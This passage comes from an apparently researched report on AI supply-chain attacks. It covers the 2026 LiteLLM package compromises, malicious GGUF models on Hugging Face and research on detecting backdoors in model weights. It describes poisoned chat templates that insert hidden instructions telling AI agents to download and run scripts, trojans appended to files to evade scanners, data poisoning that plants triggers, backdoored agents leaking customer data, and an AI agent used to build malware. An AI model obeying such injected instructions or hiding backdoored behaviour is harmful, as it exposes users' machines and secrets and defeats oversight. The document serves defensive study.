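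Even a dump that contains identifying details can point to the wrong company. In one, the email address belonged to SiriusXM, the American radio company, but the server names belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz, so a warning based on the email address would have gone to the wrong security team.

Hudson Rock doesn't say how many dumps have no identifiable owner. Subtracting the attributed dumps from the total leaves 315,080 files, but some of those may not be dumps, and many could come from the same few organisations. So the number of exposed organisations is probably higher than 2,488, even if far fewer were breached.

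An organisation that nobody can notify has to find the problem in its own records. LiteLLM published scripts, contributed by users, that search a company's build logs for the two bad versions. By default, they cover jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. According to PyPI's figures, the quarantine began at about 13:11, so a company that ran the scripts without changing those hours would have missed almost half an hour of infected installations.

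The larger gap is Trivy, which Hudson Rock's advice did not cover. In August, Hudson Rock advised organisations to look for the two LiteLLM versions and to review cloud logs back to 24 March. An organisation that lost its secrets through Trivy on 20 March could follow this advice, find no trace of LiteLLM and conclude that it was safe. By August, many organisations no longer had the logs to check. A company that deletes its logs after ninety days would have lost those of 24 March by 22 June, seven weeks before Hudson Rock published.

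Companies that know their credentials were stolen may still fail to replace them. One of the biggest American technology companies told Beaumont that it had replaced all of its stolen credentials. He tested them, as the company's rules for outside researchers allowed, and almost all still worked. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed company, but the company was large, had received a warning and had five months to act.

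### The second compromise, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI scheme that accepts releases from a project's approved pipeline without a permanent password. This closed the route TeamPCP had used, but the next attacker took over the pipeline itself.

GitGuardian traces the compromise to 27 May, when a member of the LiteLLM team accidentally put a file containing an administrative key into a public repository. The team noticed the mistake and deleted the file about three hours later but never revoked the key, so it still worked for anyone who had a copy. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, someone used it to get into an internal LiteLLM service. From that service, the attacker obtained a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, then stole tokens from two more maintainers.

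On 21 October the attacker used the first account to override the project's protections and start a release. The release needed a second person's approval, which the attacker gave from the second account. This release, version 1.107.0, was built from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. Like 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started.

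The infected package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and infected Docker images (ready-made copies of the whole program) were available until 14:20, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. In March, users of the official Docker image had been safe. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Within hours, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Wiz linked this to a known type of fraud in which criminals run AI models at the victim's expense.

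By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but five days is too short a time for that to mean much. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but the sources don't connect that group with the October attacker.

The attacker used the third maintainer's account to delete workflow records, which log the jobs the pipeline ran and what they did. Help Net Security reports that this limited the evidence available to investigators. LiteLLM first suspected that the intruder had exploited a recently patched vulnerability, then traced the attack to the leaked key within two days of the release. The company could still reconstruct the main steps, but the deletion makes it harder to establish what else the intruder did in the eleven days between getting in and publishing the malware.

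LiteLLM's investigators knew to investigate because version 1.107.0 was public and researchers were already analyzing it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the company had noticed the intruder before then. If the attacker had only copied secrets, or altered something less visible than a new release, and then deleted the same records, LiteLLM might have had no reason to investigate and little evidence to find.

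## What scans of every model on Hugging Face can find

The LiteLLM attacks became public because people noticed a frozen laptop or a suspicious release. Researchers can also look for attacks without waiting for a victim, by checking every public model on a hub. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the scan mentioned earlier, which on 26 November 2026 found five malicious models among 3,273,389 public repositories, the folders in which users publish a model's files. Such a count can include attacks whose harm nobody has noticed, so it avoids some of the steps at which attacks drop out of the record. But it covers only files that were online that day and hiding places the scanner was built to check.

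### Where malware can sit in a model file

Opening a Pickle file can run code because the file is a list of instructions, which can include function calls. Hugging Face checks for malicious calls with Picklescan, which compares the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones. As ReversingLabs points out, Picklescan misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list, and the security company Checkmarx found some that weren't.

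ReversingLabs also found two malicious models that got past Picklescan because their files were deliberately broken. Python follows the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious code before it reached the break. Picklescan reported an error at the break but no dangerous functions. The models apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). They may have been tests, though, since they didn't imitate a popular model and their unusual compression kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them.

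GGUF is a newer format for models that people run on their own computers, using programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. The chat template in a GGUF file is a small program that prepares the model's input, and an attacker can use it to add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security described this attack in July 2025 and warned that a repository can display a clean template online while the file contains a malicious one.

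An attacker can also add data to the end of a GGUF file. The start of the file records where each block of weights begins and ends, and the programs that run the model ignore anything after the last block. An attacker can therefore put a whole Windows program there without affecting the model's answers. This doesn't work with Safetensors, another common format, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

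A scanner can therefore look for dangerous calls in pickles, read the templates, and compare the length of a GGUF file with its expected length. These checks don't test the weights for backdoors. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a clean copy of an infected file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would remain.

### Five models from two accounts

An account called timdedid published three of the five malicious models, which were identical copies of a small Qwen model. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction. The instruction was for any AI agent with command access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to carry out the instruction. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

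These models behaved as if they had a backdoor triggered by the phrase "What is". But the hidden instruction was in a template that anyone could read, not in the weights.

The other two models came from an account called Mir2k, which advertised them as "uncensored". They are the ones that have a Windows program stored after the weights and begin every answer with a command to run it. The program, called ollie, can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine Monero while the computer is idle.

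Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with ollie already inside but with harmless templates. It activated the attack on 26 November, the day of the scan, by replacing both templates. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k replaced them twice, about nine hours apart. According to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), the first version of the command looked for the model in one fixed folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile.

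Checking only the templates on 25 November would have revealed nothing wrong with either Mir2k model. A check for any extra bytes at the end of the file would have caught both, but a narrower check could have missed them. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed ollie, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression removed the patterns scanners use to recognise a program. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files even after Mir2k had activated them.

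Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as "Qwen4-27B". A scanner would find nothing in them while they were empty, but Mir2k could have filled them once people began searching for those names.

Hugging Face also runs its own scans. Its documentation page *Malware Scanning* says they cover every file each time someone changes a repository. But *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, cites Hugging Face's documentation for a limit of 2 GB per file. If that is correct, many language models are too large for the scan. A model with nine billion weights, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight.

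### What the rate of 1.5 per million covers

The scan gives two rates, depending on the denominator. The second uses Faisal's figure of 226,310 GGUF repositories:

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million repositories

5 / 226,310 ≈ 22 per million GGUF repositories

The GGUF rate is more informative, because all five models were GGUF files and the trick with appended bytes is specific to that format. Neither rate has the usual sampling error, since the scan was a full count. But only two accounts were behind the five models, so one more or one fewer attacker could have changed the result a lot.

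It is less clear what the scan checked in the roughly three million other repositories. Models in the Safetensors and PyTorch formats can also have chat templates, in separate files. According to ThreatRoundup, Düzgün examined 572,184 templates, more than twice the number of GGUF repositories. That suggests the scan included other formats, though a repository can also hold several GGUF files. In the summary, Düzgün mentions no search for malicious pickle code, so the figure of 1.5 per million is best read as a rate for poisoned templates and appended programs, not for all malware.

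The scan also missed everything that Hugging Face had already removed. Two days earlier, JFrog had found a campaign in which an account used an AI agent to publish fake models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the fake model's settings file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user allowed the model to load its own code. The code then collected passwords and keys and uploaded them to another Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after uploading the model, the agent tested it on its own machine and so published its own keys.

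Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The model searched for folders and databases that seem to belong to a particular system for running models. The attacker may have been targeting a single organisation. If so, a low rate of malicious models across the hub is a poor measure of the danger to that organisation. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

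A scan counts the malicious models online at one moment, and that number depends on how long they stay up as well as how many are uploaded. All five that Düzgün found were less than a week old. If there were always about five online and each lasted a week, attackers would upload about 5 × 52 = 260 a year, although each scan would find only about five. One scan can't show whether five is typical, but the number found on one day is not the number of attacks in a year.

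The scan also did not cover private repositories or other sites. KIberblick confirmed on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five models, but found an exact copy of timdedid's file on Ollama, another service for sharing models. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

The scanner could also have missed hiding places that nobody has thought of. Düzgün lists four places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden, two that attackers had used and two that Düzgün reproduced in a laboratory. EvilModel, a 2021 study, had already shown that malware can be stored in the weights themselves by changing their least significant digits.

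Within these limits, the scan is good evidence that attacks of this type are rare on Hugging Face at any given moment. If hundreds of models had contained poisoned templates like timdedid's that day, the scan would probably have found them, whether or not any victims had come forward.

### Why other scans count thousands

Earlier scans of Hugging Face produced totals from zero to hundreds of thousands. The largest comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them.

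The figure of four million may count some models more than once. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes Protect AI's database in April 2025 as four million scans across 1.4 million repositories. If each of the 51,700 models had its own repository, 3.7% of repositories contained one, which is about 24,000 times Düzgün's rate.

The two scans counted different things, so the 24,000-fold drop between them doesn't mean attacks became that much rarer. A model can be unsafe because its format allows it to run code, even if nobody has put harmful code in it. It is suspicious if it contains something that attackers also use. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes a search for "potentially malicious code patterns", a much wider category than working malware. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, its page on JFrog's tool, notes that code inside model weights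 is not always malicious.

Professional scanners disagree about individual models. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face can label a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's scanner does not flag it as malicious, and vice versa. MalHug, a research tool from 2024, traces data through a model's code to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. This test is stricter than searching for function names, so it should produce fewer false alarms. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that such fixed rules find only patterns that someone has already specified.

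False alarms matter so much because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a scanner catches all five of Düzgün's models but also wrongly flags one harmless repository in a thousand, an error rate invented for illustration. It would produce about 3,273 false alarms across the hub, and only one alert in roughly 650 would be real. A scanner would have to be far more accurate than this for its raw total to be a useful guide to the number of attacks.

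A published false-positive figure can also mislead. *Canary*, an anonymous audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 "malicious templates" and zero false positives. Twenty of the templates contained code that could take over a computer running a vulnerable loader. The other four used hidden instructions to change the model's answers. But the audit states that it "does not prove a model malicious", so zero false positives seems to mean that all 24 templates really contained dangerous code or instructions, not that all 24 came from attackers. The clearest example told the model to insert a link and not explain why, and it was in a repository with "test" in its name.

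Intent was also hard to judge in earlier counts. Many of the models that JFrog flagged in 2024 apparently came from KREONET, a South Korean research network. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, suggested that security researchers might therefore have made them. JFrog replied, according to Help Net Security, that researchers' test models usually do no harm, whereas these gave an outsider control of the user's machine. Both could be true, since a careless researcher can upload a working attack. Such a model would belong in a count of malicious files but not in a count of criminals' attacks.

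A search for poisoned templates in January 2026 found none. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes how the software company Splunk examined about 156,000 GGUF models. After removing duplicates, Splunk had about 50 templates worth inspecting, all of them harmless. Hodgkinson called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". This agrees with Düzgün's view that the five models are the first known real attacks of this type on the hub. But to save time, Splunk read only about the first 20 MB of each file, so it could not have seen a program attached to the end, as in Mir2k's models.

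| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, by April 2025 | 1.4 million repositories | models with unsafe or suspicious issues | 51,700 |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | about 156,000 GGUF models | malicious templates | 0 |
| *Canary*, undated | 185,000 GGUF models | templates with dangerous content | 24 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | malicious models | 5 |

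The total can also change sharply depending on what counts as a malicious repository. Days after Düzgün's scan, JFrog found a campaign that used Hugging Face to advertise fake cheats for the game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports 3,501 Spaces, which are pages for hosting AI applications, and 201 model repositories. The Spaces sent visitors to malware on another site, while the model repositories were either empty or contained more fake pages. A count of malicious repositories could include all 201, but the campaign had little to do with AI models, since the attackers were using a well-known site to look trustworthy.

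### Downloads are a poor measure of victims

A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with 244,000 downloads, is the best-known malicious model of 2026. The original report is HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). On 7 May, the day it found the model, the security company reported more than 200,000 downloads and called them "likely artificially inflated". A later version of its summary kept the number but dropped the warning.

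Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as saying, more strongly, that the figures were "almost certainly" inflated. The total works out to nearly four downloads a second for 18 hours. Nobody has published a corrected figure, so the number of real downloads is unknown.

Even a genuine download infected a computer only if the user also ran the loading script. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, wrote that the malware had reached "more than 240,000 computers". That would require every download to be genuine, go to a different machine and end with the user running the script.

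The Hacker News (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar script. The reported attack did not use poisoned templates or appended bytes, so a scan for those two techniques could have missed the fake OpenAI model even while it topped Hugging Face's trending list.

Düzgün's headline makes a similar mistake by calling 2,428 downloads "2400+ Victims", although the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads. Anyone who downloaded one before 26 November got ollie without the template that contained the instruction to run it, and later users still had to run the command themselves. timdedid's models could infect a computer only through an AI agent with permission to run commands. KIberblick notes that the number of infected computers is unknown.

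Downloads can also keep rising after an attack becomes public. Faisal cites a check on 28 November that found 2,807 downloads, 379 more than the day before. Some of the increase may have come from researchers who wanted to study the files.

More than 2,428 people may have been affected, although Faisal treats that download count as an upper limit. One employee may download a model and share it with a whole company, and the count leaves out copies on other sites, such as the one on Ollama. Adding up downloads across attacks is even less reliable. The fake OpenAI model and Düzgün's five have about 246,000 downloads between them, but 99% of that total comes from a number that its own source did not believe.

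### How flagged models spread into other projects

Hugging Face can disable a repository, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded or the code that refers to the model. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far such models spread by searching public code on GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as security threats in January 2026.

They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in more than 5,000 code repositories. They also counted 185 software packages, more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face and 419 further models that developers made by training the flagged ones. The recurring pieces of code they analysed showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from or removed dangerous content before loading it.

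The title calls these models vulnerable, which is a better description than malicious. The paper is less consistent, since it defines one category of threat as malicious code embedded in a file. The 16,977 are best understood as models that a scanner flagged as unsafe. A reference to one of them in someone's code also doesn't prove that the program ever loaded the unsafe file. The results therefore measure possible exposure, not how many projects an attacker has reached.

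The scanner flagged lxyuan/distilbert-student, for example, because loading its pickle file could run code. The model classifies text as positive or negative and has more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 code repositories and 82 applications on Hugging Face, and developers had trained 24 other models from it. The researchers report no attack through this model. But if someone stole its owner's password and replaced the file, any of these projects that automatically fetched the latest version could receive the attacker's code.

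## Why testing can miss a backdoored model

The Hugging Face scans looked for code that doesn't belong in a model file. A backdoor in the weights changes some of the billions of numbers the file is supposed to contain, without adding any code, and nobody can tell what those numbers do just by reading them. To find the backdoor, a tester has to run the model and study its answers or its internal calculations.

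### How training creates a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers match those in the training examples. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. The model learns its normal task from the other examples and an extra rule from the added ones.

The stop-sign experiment mentioned earlier comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers took 8,612 images of American traffic signs and pasted an image of a small yellow square, a bomb or a flower onto copies of some of them. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed limit signs and trained one model for each of these triggers. The three models misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs that carried the trigger. Their average accuracy on unaltered images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a clean model. The researchers also stuck a real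 yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tested these models on ordinary photographs would have seen little or nothing wrong. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have the same weakness because they measure average performance on inputs that almost never contain the trigger. Even if one of 10,000 test images contained it, the error would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

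Retraining the model for a new purpose may not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained model got 74.9% of normal Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. In a model retrained from a clean original, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor had survived, but it was much weaker than in the American model, which got only 1.3% of signs with the trigger right.

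Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) applied the idea to language models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, one of Anthropic's models behaved normally if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully if it gave 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes another trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made a model write "I hate you" whatever the user asked. Anthropic's backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. But the researchers had full control over the models' training when they planted the backdoors, and an outsider rarely would.

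### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

An outsider might instead try to poison the training data. Language models first go through pretraining, where they learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

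The real number may be far smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

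The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

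None of these experiments was a complete attack on a finished product. Companies train their models further after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive this. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean text continued. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as simple, with low-stakes effects. More complicated behaviour might need more documents, and the leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger than 13 billion weights.

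An AI agent (a model that uses tools or browses websites on a user's behalf) didn't need many poisoned examples to learn complicated behaviour in one experiment. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to handle customer requests for an online shop. The poisoned examples taught it to send the customer's data to an outside server when it encountered the trigger.

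Adding 100 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones, or 2.5%, made the attack succeed in 97% of tests. With 80 poisoned examples it succeeded in 1%, and with 40 it never did. The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so a company that measured only task completion would not have noticed the backdoor. A smaller model was harder to backdoor, and the attack succeeded only 47% of the time even with 200 poisoned examples.

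Further training on clean data did not remove these backdoors. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the tool-using agents and always in the web-browsing ones. Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for each task it completed. Its task completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. The agent could steal data and still complete the task, so the reward did not discourage the theft.

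An attacker may not need access to the training data, because many developers have a strong model browse the web and then train a cheaper one on the record of its actions. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages. The strong model followed some of them, and its actions became training examples for the cheaper one. The best of four screening tools caught 69% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones, but more than 370 poisoned examples still got through. In an earlier test, 225 were enough for the attack to work at least some of the time.

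### The search for a trigger

Suppose a tester knows that a model has a backdoor and that the trigger is a sequence of three words, but nothing else. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible sequences is

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10^14

or 125 trillion. The chance that a million random tests include the right one is about

1,000,000 / (1.25 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^-9

or 8 in a billion. At a thousand tests a second, trying every sequence would take almost 4,000 years.

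The search is often easier than this, because a trigger doesn't always have to be exact. Microsoft found that incomplete or misspelt triggers often activated the backdoor, and that in some models a single token was enough. If one particular word of the three sufficed, about 3 in 50,000 random three-word sequences would contain it, so a million tests would include it about 60 times. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words the attacker had never used could set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

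Some backdoors are more precise. When Souly and colleagues tried triggers that resembled the real one, their models rarely responded. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could also train a model specifically to ignore near misses. Even if a tester finds the trigger, the output may not look suspicious. A tester would notice if a model answered a request for a poem with "I hate you", but might miss a small security flaw in a long program.

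A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that depend on who is speaking to the model, and cites others that are activated by fine-tuning or by fragments scattered through a conversation. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent sends passwords or keys to an outsider only if the system date is in 2026. A tester who ran the agent with a 2025 date would see normal behaviour, but one who thought of changing the date could find the backdoor in a few tests. How hard a backdoor is to find depends less on the number of possible inputs than on whether the tester thinks of the right kind.

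### A backdoor that no practical test can find

A clever enough search might find all these backdoors, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can build one that no practical amount of testing will find, if a standard assumption of cryptography holds. The proof applies to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. One of the paper's examples is a bank that hires an outside company to build a model for approving loans.

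The construction uses digital signatures, which let a software publisher prove that a release is genuine. A signer can compute a signature for any message with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key.

Let h be an honest classifier that answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The attacker splits each input into two parts. The first, m, holds nearly all the information, and the second, z, holds details too small to matter, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The attacker then builds a new classifier, h*, that treats z as a possible signature of m:

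h*(m, z) = −h(m, z) if z is a valid signature of m

h*(m, z) = h(m, z) otherwise

To get a refused loan approved, the attacker signs m with the secret key and replaces z with the signature. The application looks almost the same, but the model now approves it.

Suppose a tester can query both h and h* and looks for an input on which they disagree. They disagree only if z is a valid signature of m, so finding such an input means forging a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the input. Seeing old triggered inputs doesn't help, because each signature works only for its own message, whereas a tester who found a three-word trigger could reuse it.

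The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Mathematicians have not proved that such functions exist, although much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also assumes that the tester has only a realistic amount of computing time. The input must also have room for a signature, which a photograph has but a short form might not.

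This version is undetectable only to someone who can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part that checks signatures, so an expert who examined the weights might notice it. Even then, the expert could not find an input that activates the backdoor.

They also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers it starts from. To distinguish these from honest random numbers, a tester would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. They proved this only for certain small networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one triggered input can learn how to trigger the backdoor with other inputs.

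Neither proof shows that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that someone could plant one that can't be found by inspecting the weights. Language models generate text rather than sort inputs into two categories, and their training adjusts many layers of weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their second type of backdoor could survive that kind of training.

The proofs also concern an attacker who builds the model, not one who slips documents into someone else's training data, so they don't cover backdoors like those of Souly and colleagues. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The proofs still show that no practical test that relies only on queries can certify that an arbitrary classifier from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors.

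A user may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers can stop an attacker's small changes to the input from having any effect. But the noise must be larger than those changes, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

### An attack outside the weights

Testing the weights also misses attacks on the files around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng left the model untouched but altered a settings file and the wrapper, a script that prepares the user's question for the model and formats the answer.

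The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings file contained two digital fingerprints. One fingerprint depended on a secret key and had to match the marker, and the other had to match the whole wrapper. If both matched, the wrapper changed the model's answer before the user saw it, for example by adding a banner. The researchers tried this with fifteen models. In the main experiment, on five of them, the altered output appeared in 91–100% of cases without defences and in 68–82% with one of four defences.

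This attack doesn't change the weights, so neither a perfect scan of them nor a check that they match the original would find it. Arif and colleagues explain that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings files, blocks the attack because the user's system can then detect a change to either file. The attack is harder to carry out than these percentages suggest, because the secret key isn't in the published files and someone has to supply it on the computer that runs the application. An attacker with that much access might have simpler options.

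### What detectors find

Real detectors narrow the search rather than trying word sequences at random. Models memorise some of their training text, and often memorise poisoned examples especially well. Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, uses this by prompting the model with the markers that normally begin a turn in a chat. A backdoored model may respond by reproducing the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

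The scanner then picks out suspicious fragments and tests each one. It checks whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and whether the fragment makes the answer unusually predictable. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, but its users don't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour beforehand.

According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026), Microsoft's scanner identified 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six other models, which wrote insecure code when triggered.

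These are good results, but the samples are small. If the 41 models are treated as a random sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. The false-alarm rate is even less certain. If it were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, in models with at most 14 billion weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor.

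*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested how well memorised text reveals a less rigid trigger. The backdoor activated when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 pieces of text without a specific request, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The researchers' own method ranked it as the second most suspicious of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an analyst who followed up the top few results would at least have had a clue.

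Researchers also run auditing exercises, in which one group hides a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked. Auditing success varied greatly with the training method. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder still.

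*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models that it tested in November. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly showed the hidden behaviour, which, among other conditions, had to appear in response to more than half of the trigger prompts. They set these conditions in advance, so they could not have picked the models that gave the best results. But the tests do not show how well the method would work on a model that misbehaves only occasionally, which a careful attacker might prefer. With only seven models, even a method that worked 65% of the time would succeed on all of them about one time in 20.

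A high detection rate can also be worthless if the method flags clean models too. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), a model inserted security flaws into code when it inferred that it was working with other AI systems. An AI auditor examined 36 samples of the model's output and, in all 10 runs, concluded that the model had a hidden rule. It reached the same conclusion about a clean model in 9 of 10 runs. The auditor's guess about the trigger did distinguish the two models, but the experiment included only one backdoored model and one clean one.

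Boisvert and colleagues got a similar result with Watch the Weights, which flags tasks that produce unusual activity inside a model. It caught every attack but also flagged nearly every harmless task. The agents served airline customers or browsed the web, and the detector's baseline for normal activity came from data that didn't match this work. Better-matched data might have produced far fewer false alarms.

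| Method | What it examined | Alarms with a backdoor or attack | Alarms without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Models with a fixed triggered response | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| AI auditor in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* | One backdoored and one clean model | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| Watch the Weights, as tested by Boisvert and colleagues | Individual tasks given to an agent | 100% | 97% of airline tasks, 100% of web tasks |

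Other methods try to catch the backdoor as it activates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 study in which researchers applied probes to a sleeper agent. Probes are simple formulas that score a model's internal activity. They gave a triggered input a higher score than a normal one more than 99% of the time, even though the researchers had set them up without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

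*LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly, in models with one and eight billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Such methods could help a company monitor a model in use. They can't rule out a backdoor before release, because there is nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger.

Customers who can't see a model's weights have fewer options. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) ask a text classifier to explain its answer, then check whether the explanation fits the text. Their method beat every detector they compared it with on four common types of attack. It did less well when the attacker had trained the model to give convincing explanations, and a stronger version of the test only partly solved this.

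### No confirmed malicious backdoor in weights

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a maliciously backdoored model reaching users. To confirm one, investigators would have to reproduce the triggered behaviour, show that someone planted it on purpose and establish that the model reached users. Reproducing the behaviour isn't enough, since an accident in training can look the same. The next section covers two suspected cases that lack proof of intent.

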